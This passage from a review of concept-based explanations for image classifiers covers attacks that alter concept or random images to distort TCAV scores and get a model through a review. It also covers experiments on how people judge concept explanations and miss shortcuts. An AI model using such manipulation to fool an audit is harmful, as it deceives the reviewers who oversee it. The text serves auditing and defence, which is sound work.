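When the layers below the detector become random, the old concept vector loses its meaning and the analyst has to train a new one. The new detector may still work for simple concepts, since even random filters can pass on enough information to separate red pictures from blue ones. Its accuracy would then depend more on the pictures than on what the network had learned.

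### Manipulated concept vectors

Someone could try to get a model through a review by tampering with the concept examples instead of the model. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) makes small changes to the concept images, in one experiment by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, to change the concept vector computed from them. The attack also works on relative TCAV, which compares one concept directly with another. DeepDream pictures of the altered vectors looked much like those of the original vectors apart from unnatural colours, so a reviewer can't count on such pictures to reveal the manipulation.

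*GCAV* (2025) shows that an attack can greatly change TCAV scores. Shifting the activations of "dotted" images towards those of "striped" images in one layer of GoogLeNet raised the TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras from 0.52 to 0.96. The proposed defence, which makes concept vectors consistent across layers, reduced the average rise over the layers from 61.77 to 42.63 per cent, which is still a large error.

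Schnoor and colleagues attack the random images, which are the other half of the training data. An attacker can push the TCAV score towards 0 or 1 by choosing these images, without changing the concept images. *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) tries to make the vectors more robust by perturbing both sets of images before training on their activations.

Kim and colleagues' significance test offers little protection against altered concept images. It draws new random images for every run but reuses the same concept images, so a manipulated set can give consistently wrong results. A reviewer can collect a fresh set of concept images and compare the scores. Editing the concept in a few real inputs is even safer, because that test doesn't use the vector.

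## What people conclude from concept explanations

Most people who read a concept explanation will judge it by looking at the pictures, without editing inputs or erasing directions to check it. Experiments on these judgements have measured whether people recognise the concept, whether they find the explanation reasonable, and whether they can tell what the model uses. Only the third measure bears directly on reliance.

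An explanation is plausible if it looks sensible to people, which anyone can judge from the picture alone. Judging whether it is faithful requires comparing it with the network's behaviour. Suppose one network recognises wolves by the animal and another by the snow around it. A heatmap that highlights the animal is plausible for both networks but faithful only for the first. A faithful heatmap for the second would highlight the snow, and many people would call it a bad explanation.

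### Recognising the concept

To test recognition, Elisha and colleagues gave 58 people a matching task. Each participant saw a photograph with one region highlighted and chose the best match from five concepts of the same class, each illustrated by ten typical examples. The task covered five ImageNet classes and three methods, ConEx and the older ACE and MCD. Random guessing would be correct 20 per cent of the time.

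| | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches (%) | 72.1 | 58.5 | 34.3 |
| Concepts that people called recognisable (%) | 70.5 | 49.5 | 62.3 |

People matched ConEx's concepts correctly more often than ACE's or MCD's, and the difference was statistically significant. They called more of MCD's concepts recognisable than ACE's, though this difference could be due to chance, but they matched far fewer of MCD's correctly. Asking people whether they recognise a concept is therefore a poor substitute for a test with right and wrong answers. The scores also depend on more than the method, since ACE reached only 43 per cent in a similar experiment by Grobrügge and colleagues.

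An answer in this task is correct if it matches the concept the method assigned to the region. People could therefore answer every question correctly even if the network gave all the concepts a weight of zero.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable FaCT's concepts were on a five-point scale. Each concept came with the ten images that activated it most. Some participants saw a concept with heatmaps and others saw it without, and every participant rated some concepts each way. Heatmaps raised ratings by about half a point for concepts from early layers, and by less for later ones. The gain was largest for simple patterns that are hard to pick out of a whole photograph. A concept for upward curves gained 2.5 points, and one for backgrounds gained 3.

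The published comparison covers concepts whose ratings averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps. This selection probably inflates the gain, because concepts chosen for their low ratings tend to get higher ones from a second group of raters even if nothing else changes. The ratings also don't show whether people found the right meaning, since someone who confidently misreads a concept will give it a high score too.

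People can also overlook a property they don't expect to matter. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, showed 33 people photographs of someone near railway tracks. Each photograph came with a fictional AI's judgment of whether the scene was dangerous, along with five snippets from other photographs, presented as what the AI had "seen". Müller chose the snippets by hand to control what they had in common.

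In one condition, the snippets shared only a surface feature with the photograph, such as a blue jacket or an umbrella. Participants labelled each set of snippets, and only 42 per cent of their labels for these sets mentioned a surface feature. Some people just wrote "person" or "man". When the snippets closely matched the scene, 94 per cent of the labels mentioned where the person was in relation to the tracks. Shortcuts are often surface features of this kind, so a reviewer may miss one that is visible in the snippets and give the concept a harmless name.

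### Finding the explanation reasonable

Zhou and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate which of two imaginary robots was more reasonable. The robots gave the same answer for the same photograph but explained it differently, and both were the same network. One explanation used Zhou and colleagues' named concepts, with up to four highlighted regions, and the other was either a single heatmap or a set of units named by Network Dissection. For each network and pair of methods, at least 40 workers made 200 comparisons in total. On average, they preferred the named concepts for every network tested.

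In the comments, one worker preferred the concepts for a locker room because the explanation "Explains more items that are usually in a locker room". The worker was drawing on knowledge of locker rooms and had no way of knowing whether the network used those items. Others responded to length. One praised the extra pictures and detail, while another preferred a single heatmap because it was simpler.

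A developer who chose between methods based on such ratings could end up with worse explanations. If a network recognised locker rooms by a photographer's watermark, a method that reported the watermark would probably get a lower rating than one that listed benches and lockers.

In a second experiment, the two robots were different networks that gave the same answer and explained it with the same method. One was always a ResNet50. When the explanations used named concepts, workers tended to trust it more than the less accurate AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. They mostly rated it equal to a mirrored copy, as they should. This result is more useful because the ratings reflected a real difference between the networks. But Grad-CAM did about as well, and a preference for the more accurate network doesn't show that people knew what either network relied on.

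*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, a 2025 review, describes studies in which explanations by rules or examples made people more likely to follow a prediction, often even when it was wrong. In the same line of work, individual explanations did not improve people's performance significantly more than showing them the AI's confidence.

### Telling whether the model uses a known artefact

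Achtibat and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the picture. They showed crowdworkers explanations for bordered images and asked them to answer yes or no to whether the border had affected the prediction. A separate group of 25 people was assigned to each of the five explanation methods. One group saw concept relevance propagation (CRP) maps with example images chosen by relevance, and the other four saw ordinary heatmaps.

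| Method | Correct when the border mattered (%) | Correct when it did not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with examples | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in both columns, so people learned almost nothing from integrated gradients. Yet the people who used it reported the highest confidence, about 77 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for CRP. Participants also found integrated gradients and ordinary relevance propagation the clearest, and CRP the least clear, perhaps because it gave them more to take in. A review team that chose its tools by apparent clarity or users' confidence could have picked the worst one.

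With every method, people were better at spotting the border's influence than at ruling it out, so many of their flags would be wrong if few predictions depended on the artefact. If 100 out of 1,000 did, people with CRP's rates would correctly flag 89 of these but also flag 247 of the other 900, so only about a quarter of the flags would be right. With Grad-CAM, about 15 per cent would be right. "No" answers would be much more reliable, since only 11 of the 664 predictions that the CRP group cleared would depend on the border. These rates come from one conspicuous artefact and could be very different for other shortcuts.

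The comparison doesn't separate the effect of CRP's concept maps from that of the example images, because the CRP group saw both. More importantly, participants knew from the question what to look for, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the result.

Another way to test understanding is to ask people to predict the model's answers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 crowdworkers studied a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. In one task, the classifier was biased in how it told huskies from wolves. The experiment included uninformative explanations as a control, in case seeing any explanation made people pay more attention. People predicted less accurately with these explanations than with none.

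### When nobody names the shortcut

A reviewer usually doesn't know in advance which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore compared people who had been warned about possible shortcuts with people who had not. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, assessed dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted shortcut. They rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

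| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when they had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

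The medians suggest a slightly different reading for TCAV. The warning may have made people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart. People rated the faulty model one point below the normal one with or without the warning. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, which took the faulty model below the midpoint of the scale. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle whether people got better at telling the models apart. Explanations also had some effect without a warning, since people who saw no explanations rated the faulty model 4.

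The results were weak partly because TCAV can score only the concepts somebody has defined. In x-ray models that Adebayo and colleagues trained, the scores for ordinary clinical concepts did not differ detectably between a normal model and one that relied on a hospital's tag. A reviewer who tested only those concepts would have seen no sign of that reliance. Heatmaps, by contrast, often highlighted the tag even when the model did not rely on it.

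*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of unknown shortcuts. It proposes scoring any type of explanation by how well the explanation distinguishes models with a shortcut from models without one. A good score would show that the explanation contains the information needed to tell them apart, but a person might still overlook it.

In a newer experiment, from *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants get a general warning about shortcuts but aren't told which one to look for. The instructions explain shortcut learning with the example of wolves and snow, then ask people to mark suspicious concepts in two interpretable models. For one model, participants see the ten image patches that best represent each concept and mark concepts that don't focus on the right object. For the other, they read the names of the concepts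 the model relied on, drawn from a list to which the researchers had added possible shortcuts. People can find an obviously irrelevant name such as "snow" this way. But they are judging whether a concept ought to matter, so they could miss a shortcut whose name sounds relevant.

### An AI that keeps the background

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people notice that an AI relies on an irrelevant feature when the evidence is clearly visible. They used the railway setting again, with a simulated AI, 59 participants and 128 trials. In each trial, participants saw a photograph of a trespasser with the AI's verdict, "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and indicated whether the verdict was correct. They then saw five concept images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way, and rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

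The concept images could match the photograph in the person's distance from the tracks, the direction the person faced, the person's action, and the background. Each feature matched in either all five images or only two or three. A feature should match in all five if the AI uses it and vary if the AI doesn't. The first three features are relevant to danger, but the background was irrelevant here because all the photographs came from one railway testing facility and their backgrounds differed only superficially.

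A sensible reviewer should therefore give higher ratings when distance, direction and action stay the same, and when the background varies.

| Feature | Rating when the same | Rating when varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants rewarded the AI for keeping the relevant features, most of all distance, but did not penalise it for keeping the background. The last row shows a small difference in favour of keeping the background, which could be due to chance.

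The average difference was near zero mainly because most participants rated varied backgrounds and the same background similarly, rather than because strong opposing preferences cancelled out. For 40 of the 59 participants, the two ratings differed by less than 5 points. Of the rest, 14 preferred the same background and 5 preferred a varied one.

The ratings also depended on the other features. When distance, direction and action all matched, the background made no difference. This pattern resembles overfitting, where a model uses irrelevant details as well as the right features. When the distance varied, people gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. An AI that ignores the distance and matches the scenery has probably learned a shortcut, so people gave it higher ratings in the case where they should have worried most. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have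 wanted at least something to match.

An instruction video had warned participants, with an example, that concept images can be too similar, which raises doubts about whether the AI will recognise other scenes. The background was also easy to compare because it repeated exactly. In a real review, the images might share sunny weather or a rural setting even though no two scenes are alike.

Müller and Klausing offer substitution bias as a possible explanation. This is the tendency to answer an easier question than the one being asked. Participants may have asked "Does the background matter to danger?" instead of "Is the AI using the background?" and ignored the background because the answer to the easier question is no. A reviewer who made this substitution would check that the right features are present without asking what else the model is using.

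These results should be interpreted cautiously because the researchers asked participants how well the AI had done its job, not which features it used. A participant might have noticed the repeated background but thought it unimportant as long as the verdict was right. The participants were also novices, not railway or AI experts, and they saw still photographs. Researchers could follow up by asking participants whether the AI's verdict would change if the background were different.

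In Müller's earlier experiment, 33 people also preferred close matches. Over 60 trials, they gave an average rating of 62.8 to sets of snippets that matched the scene precisely. The average fell to 54.8 for sets in which everyone had the same relation to the tracks but their actions varied, as if the AI had learned the general idea of "being on the tracks". Sets that all showed the same wrong action, such as standing when the person in the photograph was walking, averaged 56.6, so people did not distinguish a useful generalisation from a consistent mistake. They gave lower ratings when the relation to the tracks was wrong (39.9), and the lowest to snippets that shared only a surface feature (31.9).

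### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and favour evidence that fits what one already believes, and to overlook or explain away the rest. People can easily fall into it when interpreting concept explanations. An analyst who has already named a filter "wheel" may read every bright spot near a tyre as confirmation and dismiss any brightness on the road as noise. The heatmap then seems to support the name, though the name shaped how the analyst read it.

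Müller's results are consistent with this bias. Participants gave precisely matching snippets 90.8 points when they agreed with the AI that a scene was dangerous, but only 40.7 when they disagreed with that verdict. Even irrelevant snippets got more than that, 44.3 points, when participants agreed with the verdict. A reviewer who judges this way will accept weak explanations of answers that look right, and those are the answers where a shortcut is hardest to see.

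This does not prove confirmation bias, because Müller had told participants they could include the correctness of the verdict in their rating. In their written reasons, participants mentioned the verdict in 74 per cent of trials and the concept in 88 per cent. An experiment could separate the two judgements by asking for one rating of the answer and another of the evidence that the AI used the concept. None of the experiments described here isolates confirmation bias this way.

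### Letting people change the concepts

People who can change a concept and see how the model's answer responds can find out whether their expectations were wrong. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, using concept bottleneck models whose concept scores people could adjust with sliders.

Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten pictures of skin conditions. The model showed them its diagnosis and its scores for clinical signs. Its diagnosis was right for 70 per cent of the pictures. Seven of the twelve used the sliders. On pictures where they used them, the experts' diagnosis matched the model's original one 66 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent on the other pictures. Furby and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust,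 because 66 per cent is closer to the model's accuracy of 70 per cent.

However, the experts chose when to use the sliders, and they may have used them when they already doubted the diagnosis. Agreeing with a model 70 per cent of the time is also useful only if the disagreements are on cases the model got wrong. The experts' accuracy was nearly the same whether or not they used the sliders (78.6 against 78.0 per cent). Experts who also had heatmaps were right more often than those without (81.7 against 75.0 per cent), but with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

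In the second trial, 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a model. Some had a model that recommended the best move 99 per cent of the time, and others had one that did so 81 per cent of the time. Seeing the concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, helped players choose the best move. With the better model, players who saw them chose it 91.0 per cent of the time, compared with 84.6 per cent for players who saw only the recommendation. With the worse model, the figures were 81.4 and 78.1 per cent. Adding sliders did not significantly improve players' choices further.

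Players who used the sliders agreed with the model in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent for players without them. But this figure counts a match with any answer the model gave, including new answers produced by moving a slider. Counting only the model's first answer, agreement was 77 per cent in both groups. Some players may have adjusted the concepts until the model agreed with them, which would reinforce confirmation bias. Furby and colleagues warn that using the sliders can lead to too much trust.

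The sliders did show how little some concepts mattered. Only 14 of the experts' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis, and only 29 of the players' 243 changes altered its recommended move. Corrections often made the concept scores more accurate without making the model's answer more accurate, so the model evidently weighted the concepts differently from the people using it. A reader can't learn this from a static list of concepts. Participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide here too, since players who had the better model but no explanation rated its explanations about as highly as some groups with concepts and sliders did.

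### Presenting evidence so that people can be wrong

Of the approaches tested so far, naming the suspected artefact has the best support. In the border experiment, people who knew what to look for did well with CRP. Even a warning about possible shortcuts led TCAV users to reject a faulty model, but Müller and Klausing's general advice about similarity was not enough. Reviewers could therefore list features, including some that nobody expects to matter, and ask a specific question about each, such as "Would the answer change if the background changed?" They could still miss a shortcut that isn't on the list.

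Richer evidence also helped. People who saw CRP's concept maps and examples wrongly blamed the border in 27 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for Grad-CAM. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, seeing explanations of two networks side by side helped crowdworkers pick the more accurate one. Neither experiment measured confirmation bias, but both gave people more to judge by than whether a single picture looked right.

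Future experiments could also test the order in which people see the evidence. In both railway experiments, participants judged the AI's verdict before they saw the concept images, so they had already formed an opinion. Reviewers could instead describe the concept images without seeing the verdict, write down which change to the input should alter the answer, and only then see what the model does. This should make it harder to fit the evidence to a conclusion afterwards, though neither experiment tried it.

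An organisation can also measure its reviewers' errors by mixing in a few models whose shortcuts it already knows and some that have none. Without the models that have no shortcuts, a reviewer who suspects every model would get a perfect score.
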